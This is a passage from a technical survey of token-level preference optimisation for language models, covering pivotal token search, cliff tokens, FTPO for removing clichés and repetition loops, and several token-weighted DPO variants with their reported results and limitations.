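Of 100 rollouts from "12 pens make", about 50 continue with "4", and 40 of these end correctly. About 40 continue with "3", and none of these end correctly. The pair is therefore "4" over "3". If the model had written "3" in its original response, the search would have found a fall in the success rate from 0.4 to 0 at the same position and could have produced the same pair. With a threshold of 0.2, the search would also have kept "8".

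The search needed rollouts from five points, whereas testing every token would have needed them from ten. The difference grows with the length of the response. For a 512-token response with one pivotal token, halving needs rollouts from about ten points instead of 512.

### Choices that are not mistakes

Pivotal tokens are often not errors. In one example from Abdin and colleagues, Phi-4 can solve an equation by multiplying both sides by each denominator or by cross-multiplying. Both methods are valid, but Phi-4 reaches the right answer more reliably with the second. In a physics question, the paired tokens are "the" and "that", either of which can follow "Given".

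As with tree search, the label therefore depends on the model that generated the rollouts. This is a reason to build the pairs with the model being trained, and to rebuild them if it improves a lot.

A token's probability also doesn't reliably show whether it helps. In the GPT-4o solution behind the argument about diluted gradients, the most likely token was "product" (probability 0.66) where the solution has the helpful "negative", and "(b)" (0.88) where it has the harmful "(a)". A pair at the first position would have to work against the most likely token, while a pair at the second would reinforce a choice the model already makes most of the time.

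Measuring entropy, a model's uncertainty about the next token, would take less compute than sampling rollouts. But *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) reports that entropy-based methods often pick positions where the candidates mean nearly the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". A model can be unsure which of these to write even when the choice doesn't affect the answer. Sampling rollouts from each candidate avoids this error because the success rates come out the same.

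### What the search can miss

If the success probabilities are exact, every token that the search keeps is pivotal. But the search can miss pivotal tokens unless the probability of success rises or falls nearly steadily over the response. A rise and a fall within one segment can cancel out, in which case the search drops the segment.

Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) give an example of such a response in *Cliff Tokens*. They sample rollouts after every token, instead of splitting, to find "cliff tokens", which sharply lower the success probability. In one solution by Qwen3 4B, this probability fell from 0.69 to 0.34 at one token and later from 0.44 to 0.16 at another. It then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and corrected its arithmetic. The net change was only 0.11, so a search with a threshold of 0.2 would drop a segment with these endpoints and miss both falls. Recoveries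 were common in their data, where 32.4% of the 358 solutions with at least one cliff token still ended correctly. The search therefore misses more of these falls in models that often correct themselves.

The probabilities are also only estimates. With 64 rollouts at each of two points, the estimates differ by 0.2 or more in about 3% of cases even if the true success rate is 50% at both. Ko and colleagues therefore require a fall of more than 0.1 plus 1.645 standard errors, or between 0.18 and 0.24 with 64 rollouts. The required fall is larger when the estimates are less certain, but it is not adjusted for the number of tokens tested. If success stayed at exactly 50% for 300 tokens, testing each one would yield about one false cliff on average. Splitting requires fewer comparisons, so there are fewer chances of a false alarm.

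Abdin and colleagues limited their search for pivotal tokens to success probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. Pivotal tokens are rare outside this range because a finished response is either right or wrong, so the probability of success ends at 1 or 0. If it starts at 0.95, a correct response changes it by only 0.05, and the search stops at once. If it starts between 0.2 and 0.8, every response changes it by at least 0.2. The drawback is that the method produces no pairs from problems the model almost never solves. Ko and colleagues found no cliff tokens in 30 wrong solutions by Llama 3.2 1B to problems from the 2025 AIME competition, because the probability of success never exceeded 0.05.

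The search also requires an answer that a program can check, so it can't produce pairs about tone, tact or clear organisation.

Even with checkable answers, the rollouts take a lot of compute. Ko and colleagues used 4,047 GPU-hours on 1,610 solutions and found 709 cliff tokens, or 2.5 GPU-hours per solution and 5.7 per cliff token. Splitting takes much less compute, but 250,000 pairs would still require 160 million completions if each pair took 64 rollouts from each of ten points.

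### The Phi-4 ablation

Abdin and colleagues trained Phi-4 with two rounds of DPO. The first used about 250,000 examples, nearly all of them single-token pairs. Around 133,000 came from multiple-choice questions, 77,000 from mathematics and 38,000 from programming. The remaining 3,000 covered safety and acknowledging gaps in the model's knowledge.

The second round used about 850,000 pairs of whole responses to prompts from public datasets, including prompts about safety. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Phi-4 itself wrote the responses, and GPT-4o scored them for accuracy, style and detail. In nearly two thirds of the pairs, the label depended on accuracy alone.

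They tested the model after supervised fine-tuning, after each round on its own, and after both:

| Test | Fine-tuning only | Single-token round | Whole-response round | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 47.3 | 53.6 | 52.4 | 56.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 77.1 | 80.5 | 77.6 | 80.4 |
| MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice knowledge) | 61.9 | 70.0 | 67.2 | 70.4 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended replies) | 56.7 | 66.5 | 69.8 | 75.4 |
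| DROP (reading comprehension) | 82.8 | 86.1 | 71.8 | 75.5 |
| IFEval (exact instructions) | 66.2 | 63.0 | 63.0 | 63.0 |

On MATH, the whole gain came from the single-token round. Whole-response pairs added half a point when used alone and nothing when used after the single-token round. The two rounds had similar effects on GPQA. The 1.2-point difference between them is only two or three questions, because the version of GPQA that Abdin and colleagues used has 198 questions.

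More surprisingly, single-token pairs about checkable questions raised the Arena-Hard score by 9.8 points, although no judge had compared any complete replies. The whole-response round raised it by 13.1 points, but GPT-4o labelled its pairs and a GPT-4 model judges Arena-Hard, so some of that gain may reflect preferences the two models share.

The whole-response round lowered the DROP score by 11 points, while the single-token round raised it by 3.3. Abdin and colleagues believe that DROP's scoring does not accurately measure the model's ability. Every version lost 3.2 points on IFEval, so single-token pairs did not preserve the model's ability to follow exact instructions.

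They conclude that single-token pairs help most on reasoning and that the two rounds complement each other. This summarises the scores fairly, but it doesn't show that single-token pairs are better because they are finer. The first round used multiple-choice, mathematics and coding questions, which resemble the reasoning tests, while the second used general prompts. Automatic checks labelled the first round's pairs, and a judge model labelled the second's. The second round also had more than three times as many pairs, and other models wrote many of its responses. Any of these differences could have produced the pattern in the table, and the model with both rounds also trained on more data than the others.

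The missing control would be fairly easy to run, because the search already produces many complete, checked answers to the same questions, both correct and incorrect. A developer could pair these as whole responses and train a second model on them. The questions, labels and source of the text would stay the same, and only the granularity would differ. If that model did as well on MATH, the gain would have come from the questions and the automatic checks.

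### An independent test on smaller models

A literature search found no repetition of the Phi-4 experiment at its original scale. The community post *Introducing Pivotal Token Search (PTS)* presents a public implementation of the method, but the closest independent test is by Ko and colleagues.

They first checked that cliff tokens cause failures. For each wrong solution that contained one, they sampled new continuations from just before the first cliff token and from just after it. With Llama 3.1 8B on GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, a single continuation reached the correct answer 60% of the time if it started before the token and 23% if it started after. These continuations were separate from the ones used to identify the token, so false alarms cannot explain the difference.

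Depending on the model, 38 to 82% of these tokens were the model's most probable choice rather than unlucky samples. Ko and colleagues sort them into three types. The last column shows how much training reduced the average probability of such tokens in test solutions, using the largest reduction among three models.

| Type | Model's view of the token | Share, Qwen3 8B | Share, Llama 3.1 8B | Largest fall, in percentage points |
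|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | first choice, nearly certain | 47.9% | 22.0% | 0.06 at most |
| Uncertain | first choice, less certain | 34.4% | 25.2% | 4.99 |
| Sampled-off | not the first choice | 17.7% | 52.8% | 2.72 |

An entropy filter would miss the deterministic type completely, since the model shows almost no uncertainty there.

Ko and colleagues built pairs from cliff tokens in solutions to the GSM8K training problems. At each cliff token, they took the model's ten most probable tokens as candidates and sampled 64 rollouts from each. Every candidate that did not cause a cliff became the preferred token in a pair with the cliff token. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 0.6B on these single-token pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, using one type of cliff at a time.

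Pairs from uncertain and sampled-off cliffs raised average accuracy on GSM8K, GSM1K and MATH problems for all three models. Pairs from deterministic cliffs helped the two smaller models less and barely changed the 8B model's accuracy. These results support the claim that single-token pairs can improve reasoning, and the gain on MATH shows that the improvement extends beyond problems like those in training. But the experiment compares different kinds of single-token pair, so it does not isolate the effect of granularity.

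The result for deterministic cliffs is weak because DPO's loss depends on the log-probability margin between the two tokens, however little their probabilities change. Suppose one update lowers the rejected token's logit by 0.5 and raises the preferred token's by 0.5. If the rejected token starts at a probability of 0.50 and the preferred token at 0.30, the rejected token falls to about 0.30. If they start at 0.995 and 0.001, the rejected token falls only to 0.991. The margin grows by 1 in both cases, so the loss falls by the same amount, although the model's behaviour hardly changes in the second case.

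This could become a larger problem for stronger models, because the share of deterministic cliffs rose with model size in both the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. The largest model tested had only 8 billion parameters, though, so the trend may not continue.

Even the successful pairs moved the average probability of cliff tokens in new solutions by less than five percentage points. Small shifts can still matter if a solution contains several decisions. If a solution depends on getting five independent choices right, raising the chance of getting each one right from 80% to 85% raises the solution's chance of success from 33% to 44%.

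### Final Token Preference Optimization

The other way to find a position is to look for an unwanted phrase. *Antislop* (Paech, Roush and colleagues, 2025), presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tries to remove the clichés that make machine-written text recognisable. It compares 2,000 stories by each model with human writing and lists the words and phrases that the model overuses most. In stories by Gemma 3 12B, the name "Elara" appeared about 85,000 times as often as in human text.

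Paech and colleagues then generated new stories with a program that scans the text for banned phrases. When one appears, the program returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and samples again. This removes the phrases without training, but the backtracking cuts generation speed by 69 to 96%. They therefore also used the program to collect training data. Each time it backtracks, it saves the text so far, the token that began the phrase, and a set of plausible alternatives. For instance, after "Once upon a time, Princess", "Elara" is the rejected token, and "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde" are preferred.

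Their training method, Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), has a loss with three parts:

L = L_pref + λ₁ L_target + λ₂ L_rest

The first part compares the logit z_r of the rejected token with the logit z_c of each preferred token c:

L_pref = Σ_c w_c log( 1 + exp(m − Δ_c) ) / Σ_c w_c, where Δ_c = z_c − z_r

The number m is the lead each preferred token should reach. At the default of 2, a preferred token must be e² ≈ 7.4 times as probable as the rejected one. The weight w_c is (m − Δ_c)/m, limited to between 0 and 1. It shrinks as a preferred token approaches the required lead and is 0 once the token reaches it, so the token no longer contributes to this part of the loss.

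The other two parts keep the logits close to their values z^ref in the reference model:

L_target = average over the rejected and preferred tokens of max( |z_j − z_j^ref| − τ, 0 )²

L_rest = average over all other tokens of ( z_j − z_j^ref )²

The logits of the preferred and rejected tokens can move by up to τ without a penalty, but any movement of another token's logit adds to the loss. L_rest therefore works against a side effect of standard DPO, in which a preferred token can lose probability to a third token.

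Paech and colleagues apply the penalty to logits because probabilities must sum to 1. If "Elara" falls from 0.6 to 0.05, the other tokens must gain a total of 0.55. A penalty on probabilities would resist that gain and push on the logits of unrelated tokens. The logit penalty has a small flaw, because it also penalises an equal shift of all logits, which changes no probability.

FTPO also stops at a different point from DPO. Suppose "Elara" starts with probability 0.6 and "Nadia" with 0.05, so Δ is −2.5. FTPO stops pushing "Nadia" ahead of "Elara" once Δ reaches 2, an increase of 4.5. After the same increase with β = 0.1, DPO's scaling factor has dropped from 0.5 to 0.39, so DPO still pushes with 78% of its original strength.

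### FTPO and DPO on the same pairs

Paech and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B with both methods on the same data, although DPO can use only one preferred token per example. Other models judged the stories. A diversity score of 100 means the vocabulary is as varied as it was before training.

| Training | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Quality of long stories | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
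| None | 0% | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100.0 |
| FTPO, 2,000 phrases | 92.4% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101.1 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82.0% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91.0 |
| FTPO, 8,000 phrases | 83.4% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95.1 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81.4% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 73.9 |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO and did far less damage. The version trained on 2,000 phrases still lost 3.1 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while DPO lost 4.9. On Mistral Small, FTPO removed 89% of the banned phrases. With Llama 3.3 70B, Paech and colleagues had to restrict training to the final layer to prevent repetition, and FTPO removed only 66%.

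The damage from DPO shows that a single-token pair does not guarantee a small, local change. Paech and colleagues progressively raised the target share of pairs in which the preferred token was more likely than the rejected one. DPO reached about 40% before the writing deteriorated badly, while FTPO came close to 100%.

An ablation suggests that FTPO depends heavily on its stopping point. With the default settings, FTPO lowered the logit of the rejected token by 3.9 on average, and the writing-quality score was 67.9. Raising the required lead from 2 to 16 effectively removed the stopping point. The logit then fell by 7.0, the score dropped to 19.6, and the model's output degraded into repetitions of a single word. Removing the penalty on the rejected and preferred logits reduced the score to 39.7.

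Part of DPO's poor result comes from the choice of β. At β = 0.1, giving the preference label a probability of 90% takes a margin of 22, and in a single-token pair two logits have to supply all of it. At β = 1, the required margin is 2.2, close to the lead of 2 in FTPO. A β that suits whole-response pairs can therefore be far too low for single tokens. When Paech and colleagues tested β = 1 with 1,000 banned phrases, DPO reduced quality by less than 1%, but it removed only 74.7% of the phrases, compared with 94.4% for FTPO.

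The experiment does not show how much of the remaining advantage comes from having several preferred tokens. If DPO raises the probability of only "Nadia", it may replace one overused name with another.

### Breaking repetitive loops

Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*, a company post from July 2026, applies FTPO to a different fault. Small reasoning models sometimes write a passage such as "Wait, let me reconsider" and then repeat it until they run out of space. Each repetition makes the next one more likely, so the loop is hard to leave. Liquid AI calls this a doom loop and calls its remedy Antidoom. Sam Paech, who led the work on Antislop, also wrote this post, so it is not an independent replication.

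To collect pairs, Liquid AI has the model answer difficult mathematics and coding prompts. It then looks for passages that repeat at least four times and cover at least 60 characters. The first token of the first repeat is the rejected token, and up to 20 plausible alternatives are the preferred tokens. For an early version of its LFM2.5 2.6B model, the token that most often began a loop was "the", at 11.4%, followed by "So", "Alternatively", "Wait" and "But". These words are useful elsewhere, so Liquid AI evens out how often each token appears in the data. Without this step, training suppresses common words too strongly and harms the model's reasoning.

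The share of responses with loops fell from 10.2% to 1.4% for the LFM2.5 model. For Qwen3.5 4B, it fell from 22.9% to 1% when the model always output its most probable token. Benchmark scores also rose, which Liquid AI attributes entirely to the reduction in looping, since the pairs contain no new mathematics or code. This is plausible because a model stuck in a loop never gives an answer. A stricter test would compare scores only on prompts where the original model did not loop. If the explanation is right, those scores should stay the same.

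Liquid AI stops training early, once the preferred tokens win in 35% of the pairs, because longer training tended to degrade the model and often caused new loops. Even with early stopping, other tokens can start new loops, some of which a second round of data collection and training can remove. Generating the 20,000 pairs took about an hour on eight GPUs, and training took one or two hours on one, for a total of about ten GPU-hours. Ko and colleagues would need more than that to find two cliff tokens by testing every position, although the hardware and models differ.

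### Choosing a path and removing a habit

Pivotal token search and FTPO both train on what comes next after a fixed prefix, but their labels mean different things.

| | Pivotal token search | FTPO |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | make a correct answer more likely | remove a phrase or a loop |
| Evidence for the label | outcomes of rollouts | a match with a list or a repetition |
| Preferred side | one token that raises success | several plausible tokens |
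| Main cost | rollouts at many points | generating text that contains the fault |

FTPO's labels are easy to produce because nobody checks how the text continues after the preferred tokens. This hardly matters for a princess's name, since almost any other name will do, but it would matter a lot for the number of packs, because "5" and "6" are plausible alternatives to "3" but just as wrong. For FTPO's several preferred tokens to help with reasoning, a developer would have to test each one with rollouts, as Ko and colleagues did with their ten candidates.

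The two uses also need different kinds of generalisation. A developer who wants to remove "Elara" wants the model to avoid the name in nearly every story, so thousands of pairs can train the same behaviour. A preference for "4" over "3" is right for 12 pens but wrong for 9. That pair is useful only if the model learns to divide correctly in similar situations, and the two digits contain no explanation of how to divide. Liquid AI's data fall between these cases, since "Wait" should become less likely when the model is stuck but not when it has noticed a real error.

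This difference may explain why DPO improved Phi-4 but damaged Gemma. The pairs for Phi-4 covered many decisions, and a token rejected in one context could be preferred in another, so general reductions in a particular token's probability would tend to cancel out. In the pairs for Gemma, the rejected token was repeatedly one to which the model assigned a high probability. No experiment has tested this explanation, and the models and training settings also differed.

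## Weighting tokens inside full-length pairs

A search for decisive tokens takes a lot of sampling, and it works only for faults that a program can detect. A developer can instead keep ordinary pairs of whole responses and change how much each token counts in the loss. This works with any existing preference dataset. Choosing the weights is the hard part, and researchers disagree about which tokens should get more.

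### The weighted margin

The standard margin M adds up the log-ratios of the preferred response's tokens and subtracts those of the rejected response's tokens. The weighted version multiplies each term by a token weight:

M_w = Σ_t w⁺_t log [ π(y⁺_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y⁺_t | x, earlier tokens) ] − Σ_t w⁻_t log [ π(y⁻_t | x, earlier tokens) / π_ref(y⁻_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

The loss is still −log σ(βM_w), which reduces to standard DPO when every weight is 1. Training treats the weights as constants, so each weight multiplies its token's gradient.

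In the pens pair, the push on the logits totals 2.0 at the choice between "4" and "3" and 2.8 over all later tokens, so the decisive choice accounts for 42% of the push. Giving every later token a weight of 0.25 cuts their total to 0.7 and raises that share to 74%, without changing the answers or the label.

Weighting tokens cannot create a contrast that the pair lacks. Suppose the preferred answer is "£8. You need 4 packs at £2 each." and the rejected one is "12 pens make 3 packs, so £6." Even with all the weight on "4" and "3", the model would learn to write "4" after "You need" and to avoid "3" after "12 pens make". A single-token pair would instead contrast the two numbers in the same context.

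A weight also changes how far a token has to move, because it acts like a multiplier on β. If both tokens of a single-token pair have a weight of 3, the margin needed for a label probability of 90% at β = 0.1 falls from 22 to 7.3. A heavy token therefore gets a stronger push at first but needs a smaller change. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, regard this as an advantage, and derive the weighted loss from a KL penalty that is stricter for heavy tokens, where they expect the greatest risk of over-optimisation. Dutulescu and colleagues caution that the original DPO proof does not cover their own weighted loss, because a weighted sum is no longer the log-ratio of two probability distributions.

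### Weights from contrasting models

One way to estimate a token's importance is to compare a model that favours good responses, π⁺, with one that favours bad responses, π⁻. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, set the weight to

w_t = exp( μ r_t ), where r_t = log [ π⁺(y_t | x, earlier tokens) / π⁻(y_t | x, earlier tokens) ]

They limit r_t to between −0.5 and 1.5, and set μ to 1 for the preferred response and −1 for the rejected one. Weights therefore range from 0.61 to 4.48 in the preferred response and from 0.22 to 1.65 in the rejected one. If π⁺ gives "4" a probability of 0.7 and π⁻ gives it 0.3, "4" has a weight of 2.3 in the correct answer. If both models give "packs" the same probability, "packs" has a weight of 1.

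The formula comes from importance sampling, which reweights data from one distribution to stand in for data from another. Liu and colleagues argue that equal weights would be right for an ideal dataset in which every token of a response had the same expected reward. Their weights are meant to correct for how the real data differ from this ideal.

They tried three ways to obtain the contrasting models. The one that takes the least compute gives a single model two opposite instructions, to be a harmless or a harmful assistant. Another fine-tunes one copy on the preferred responses and one on the rejected responses. The one that takes the most compute trains one copy with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. The table shows the percentage of LLaMA 2 7B's responses that a safety classifier classified as safe after the model was trained on each of two datasets.

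| Training | PKU-SafeRLHF | Anthropic-HH |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.4% | 56.7% |
| TIS-DPO, opposite instructions | 75.9% | 55.9% |
| TIS-DPO, fine-tuned models | 89.6% | 81.4% |
| TIS-DPO, DPO-trained models | 96.7% | 92.6% |

The trained contrasts made a large difference, and helpfulness scores stayed about the same or rose. The row for opposite instructions may contain a copying error, since eight of its scores are identical to those Liu and colleagues report for TDPO, the token-level loss with added KL terms. With every weight set to 1, the safety rate on PKU-SafeRLHF was 74.9%, so the gain came from the weights, not the rest of the loss.

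Their control with random weights produced only 21% safe responses, far below DPO, but this result is harder to interpret. They describe the weights as random numbers between the two limits, −0.5 and 1.5. If they mean this literally and drew the weights uniformly, about a quarter of the weights were negative and pushed tokens in the wrong direction.

If the two contrasting models are trained on the preference labels, they also learn the labels' biases. On the BA-DPO data, for example, a DPO-trained π⁺ would make the planted signatures more likely and π⁻ would make them less likely, so TIS-DPO would probably give the signatures extra weight. More generally, the weights depend on how DPO has already assigned credit to tokens, which may be wrong.

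The method has done less well in other researchers' tests. Its average score was 0.32 points above DPO's in the experiment by Dutulescu and colleagues, and 0.36 and 0.58 points above in the two comparisons by Nguyen and colleagues. Those tests measured knowledge, reasoning and programming rather than safety, where a few words, such as a refusal, may matter more.

AttentionPO, a method by Huang and colleagues, weights tokens without training extra models. It prompts the reference model to judge which of the two responses is better and records how much attention the model gives each response token when producing its one-token verdict. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model draws on earlier tokens. The method averages these values over both orders of the two responses and rescales them so that the mean weight in each response is 1. This takes two extra passes through the model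 per pair. The weights are very uneven. In the training data for one Llama 3 8B model, the heaviest token in a preferred response had on average about 33 times its usual weight. Words such as "True", "No" and "Neutral" received the highest weights. Huang and colleagues report gains of up to 4% over SimPO on AlpacaEval. However, the attention a token receives doesn't show whether changing that token would change the verdict.

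### Counting only uncertain tokens

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses a simpler rule. A token has a weight of 1 if the model gives it a probability at or below the average for its response, and 0 otherwise. Training already calculates these probabilities, so the rule needs no extra computation.

In the toy model of the pens pair, the average token probability is about 0.75 in each answer if the three opening tokens are equally probable. The rule keeps "12", "pens", "make" and the number of packs, and drops everything else, including the prices. The opening tokens are the same in both answers, so they cancel and leave only "4" against "3". The rule thus reduces a whole-response pair to a single-token pair without any search, but only because the decisive token happened to be uncertain.

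To support the rule, Yoon and colleagues report that a few tokens in a sample of responses had much larger gradients than the rest. Tokens with low probabilities tended to have the larger gradients, as the formula 2(1 − p) for the logit gradient would lead us to expect. Neither finding shows that these tokens explain the preference, since a surprising word can be irrelevant to it.

The third, a training experiment, is much more informative. Yoon and colleagues trained separate models on only the high-probability tokens, only the low-probability tokens, and all tokens. All three models learned to separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones. But training on only the high-probability tokens did not improve results on AlpacaEval 2 and sometimes made them worse, while training on only the low-probability tokens worked better than training on all tokens.

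They built ConfPO on SimPO, the variant without a reference model, and then applied the same rule to DPO. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Training | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| SimPO, all tokens | 27.1 | 27.0 |
| SimPO, random tokens | 23.3 | 24.0 |
| SimPO, uncertain tokens (ConfPO) | 28.9 | 28.3 |
| DPO, all tokens | 18.1 | 25.4 |
| DPO, uncertain tokens | 23.3 | 29.4 |

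The random selection kept the same share of tokens as ConfPO, about 40% at the start of training, so the gain does not come from simply counting fewer tokens. The comparison with DPO is less controlled, because Yoon and colleagues took the standard DPO models from another team instead of retraining them. For instruction-tuned models, ConfPO's gain over SimPO was 2.1 points with Mistral but only 0.3 with Llama.

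The rule would discard most of the deterministic cliff tokens that Ko and colleagues found, which are mistakes a model makes with near certainty. Standard DPO barely changes these tokens either.

### Discounting tokens that wrong labels push hardest

*PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) starts from the problem of wrong labels. If an annotator marks the worse response as preferred, DPO pushes every token in the wrong direction, and pushes hardest on those with the largest gradients.

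They compare the average gradient on the mislabelled data with the gradient that correct labels would give. The difference is a gradient bias, and they look for the weights that minimise an upper limit on it. Their theorem gives

w_t ∝ exp( −λ η ‖∇δ_t‖ )

Here η is the probability that the pair has the wrong label, and δ_t is the preferred response's log-ratio at position t minus the rejected response's. The constant λ sets how strongly the weights may vary. Because η is the same for every token in a pair, the weights within the pair depend only on the size of the gradient. The theorem therefore gives less weight to the tokens that ConfPO keeps.

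Neither η nor the gradient of each token is practical to measure during training, so Zhu and colleagues use a substitute:

w_t = 1.5 × exp( −0.3 × (F⁻_t − F⁺_t) )

F⁺_t and F⁻_t are the ranks of the two tokens' probabilities among all tokens in the batch, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. If the preferred token ranks at 0.9 and the rejected one at 0.2, the weight is 1.85. With the ranks swapped, it is 1.22. (An overview figure in the paper omits the minus sign, which would reverse the effect.)

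Swapping the two responses changes this substitute weight but not the theorem's, because the size of the gradient stays the same. The substitute gives more weight to positions where the model already agrees with the label. Across 8,752 tokens, the difference in ranks had a correlation of 0.45 with the theorem's quantity, the size of the gradient multiplied by the noise rate, so it accounts for only about 20% of the variation in that quantity.

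The practical version also does not suppress any token compared with standard DPO. The difference in ranks lies between −1 and 1, so every weight is between 1.11 and 2.02, and the average effect is similar to raising β by half. In the hyperparameter search, the overall factor of 1.5 mattered more than the part that varies between tokens, but the reported results include no run with a uniform weight of 1.5.

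For their tests, Zhu and colleagues deliberately made some labels in the datasets wrong. They trained models on Anthropic-HH and gave each the same 100 prompts. The table shows how many responses a classifier judged safe.

| Share of wrong labels | DPO | Best other robust method | PORT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 45 | 54 | 56 |
| 30% | 42 | 53 | 55 |
| 40% | 38 | 48 | 53 |

PORT's lead over DPO is large, but its lead over the best alternative is only two to five prompts. The alternatives all treat each response as a whole, so we do not know how PORT compares with other ways of weighting tokens. The safety score also rewards irrelevant answers. In the paper's example of a harmless response, a user asks how to push their sister into a river, and the PORT model describes its Mother's Day at length.

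### When a large gradient is useful

ConfPO and the PORT theorem lead to opposite token weights because they assume different things about the labels. ConfPO takes the labels as given and identifies the tokens the model learns most from, while the theorem identifies those that would harm it most if the label were wrong.

At the start of training, wrong labels alone do not justify down-weighting large gradients. Every pair has a margin of zero, so swapping its labels reverses the gradient without changing its size. If 30% of labels are wrong, the expected gradient for every token is 70% − 30% = 40% of its value with correct labels. Multiplying all weights by 2.5 would restore that value, while reducing them would shrink the gradient further.

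This changes once the model has learned the true preferences. Suppose β = 0.1 and the model favours the truly better response by a margin of 20. The scaling factor is then 0.12 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.88 for a mislabelled one. If 30% of the labels are wrong, the correct pairs contribute 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.08 and the mislabelled ones 0.3 × 0.88 = 0.26. Most of the remaining push is in the wrong direction, and it is strongest on the tokens with the largest gradients.

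Zhu and colleagues reach the same conclusion in general terms. If annotators make mistakes at a constant rate, the paper's guarantee holds only if that rate exceeds the average of σ(−βM), where M is the margin in favour of the true preference. For a rate of 30% and β = 0.1, this requires a margin of more than about 8.5. If annotators make more mistakes on close comparisons, the guarantee holds when the annotators' choices are less certain than the model's predictions. In both cases, the guarantee covers only small departures from equal weights.

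ConfPO's rule is therefore better suited to mostly correct labels and early training, and the theorem's rule to noisy labels and late training. It is uncertain at what point the theorem's rule becomes the better choice. Zhu and colleagues cite an estimate that 20 to 40% of the labels in common preference datasets are wrong. If that applies to UltraFeedback, whose prompts Yoon and colleagues used, then uncertain tokens were worth keeping even with that much noise.

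The two methods disagree less in practice than in theory. An unlikely token in the rejected response raises the practical PORT weight, and ConfPO keeps it too. They conflict over unlikely tokens in the preferred response. ConfPO counts these tokens because they are what the model has yet to learn, while PORT treats them as a sign that the label may be wrong. Neither rule can distinguish a correct answer that the model considered unlikely from an incorrect one with the wrong label. A direct test would be to train models with each method on the same pairs while varying the share of wrong labels.

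### Sparing what the rejected response got right

A token's weight can also depend on how penalising it would affect the preferred response. When DPO lowers the probability of "6" in "12 pens make 3 packs, so £6", it may also make the model worse at the multiplication that the correct answer needs. The GAW-PO method of Dutulescu and colleagues tries to detect such cases from the gradients.

Let g_t be the gradient of one rejected token's log-probability and g⁺ a gradient that represents the preferred response. If their dot product is positive, the same parameter changes would make both more probable, so penalising the token works against the preferred response. GAW-PO calculates this dot product twice, once with the preferred response from the same pair and once with the average over all preferred responses in the dataset. It takes the larger result, s_t, and sets

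w_t = σ( −s_t / max |s| )

where the maximum covers all tokens of the same rejected response. Tokens in the preferred response keep a weight of 1. The fraction lies between −1 and 1, so the weights on rejected tokens lie between 0.27 and 0.73, with an average of 0.489. Every rejected token therefore gets a smaller penalty than in standard DPO, including those that conflict most with the preferred response.

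Dutulescu and colleagues divide each token's gradient by 2(1 − p) when they calculate g⁺, so that a few surprising tokens do not dominate the result. This reduces the influence of the tokens that ConfPO selects, but only in g⁺, the direction used for comparison.

The table breaks down their comparison on one model, Olmo 3 7B, and one preference dataset. It shows averages over three runs for all 11 benchmarks and the scores on four of them. TI-DPO weights tokens by how strongly the output depends on them and by their position. AAO lowers the weight of tokens that have a close match in the other response.

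| Method | Average of 11 | BBH (reasoning) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | GPQA (science) | Omega 500 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 39.86 | 44.40 | 20.30 | 31.47 | 11.53 |
| DPO | 41.02 | 45.45 | 21.36 | 33.26 | 12.27 |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | 45.33 | 21.88 | 34.08 | 12.33 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | 45.13 | 21.24 | 31.55 | 12.13 |
| AAO | 40.52 | 44.87 | 20.92 | 30.88 | 11.93 |
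| GAW-PO | 41.99 | 49.81 | 24.78 | 29.76 | 11.60 |

GAW-PO had the highest average and ranked first on eight of the 11 benchmarks. Most of its lead over DPO comes from BBH and LiveCodeBench; its average lead on the other nine is only 0.33 points. On GPQA, it scored 3.5 points below DPO and also below the model without preference training. On Omega 500, it scored 0.67 points below DPO, which is within the variation between runs. TI-DPO and AAO had lower averages than DPO, so weighting tokens does not always improve on DPO.

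Dutulescu and colleagues tested their own method and trained it with a learning rate five times DPO's. In a separate experiment at equal learning rates, the two methods behaved similarly when β was fairly large. Their method's lead of 0.97 points in the main comparison, at β = 0.1, may therefore come mainly from the learning rate.

That separate experiment is better evidence for GAW-PO. Dutulescu and colleagues trained the model with both methods at seven values of β, from 0.2 down to 0.002. DPO did best at about 0.02, then got worse and lost almost all of its performance at 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving as β fell and reached 47.82 at the lowest value, above DPO's best result. The gain from lowering β was six times GAW-PO's lead in the main comparison, so β = 0.1 was a poor setting for judging these methods on this model.

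Because GAW-PO roughly halves the total penalty on rejected responses, the researchers also trained two controls at β = 0.002. One gave every rejected token the average weight of 0.489, and the other gave each token a random weight between 0 and 1.

| Weights on rejected tokens | Average of 11 | HumanEval+ (programming) | BBH | GPQA | Omega 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAW-PO | 47.82 | 75.35 | 67.79 | 35.04 | 12.33 |
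| Uniform | 45.73 | 62.40 | 64.96 | 34.75 | 13.20 |
| Random | 44.46 | 53.88 | 63.96 | 34.82 | 13.53 |

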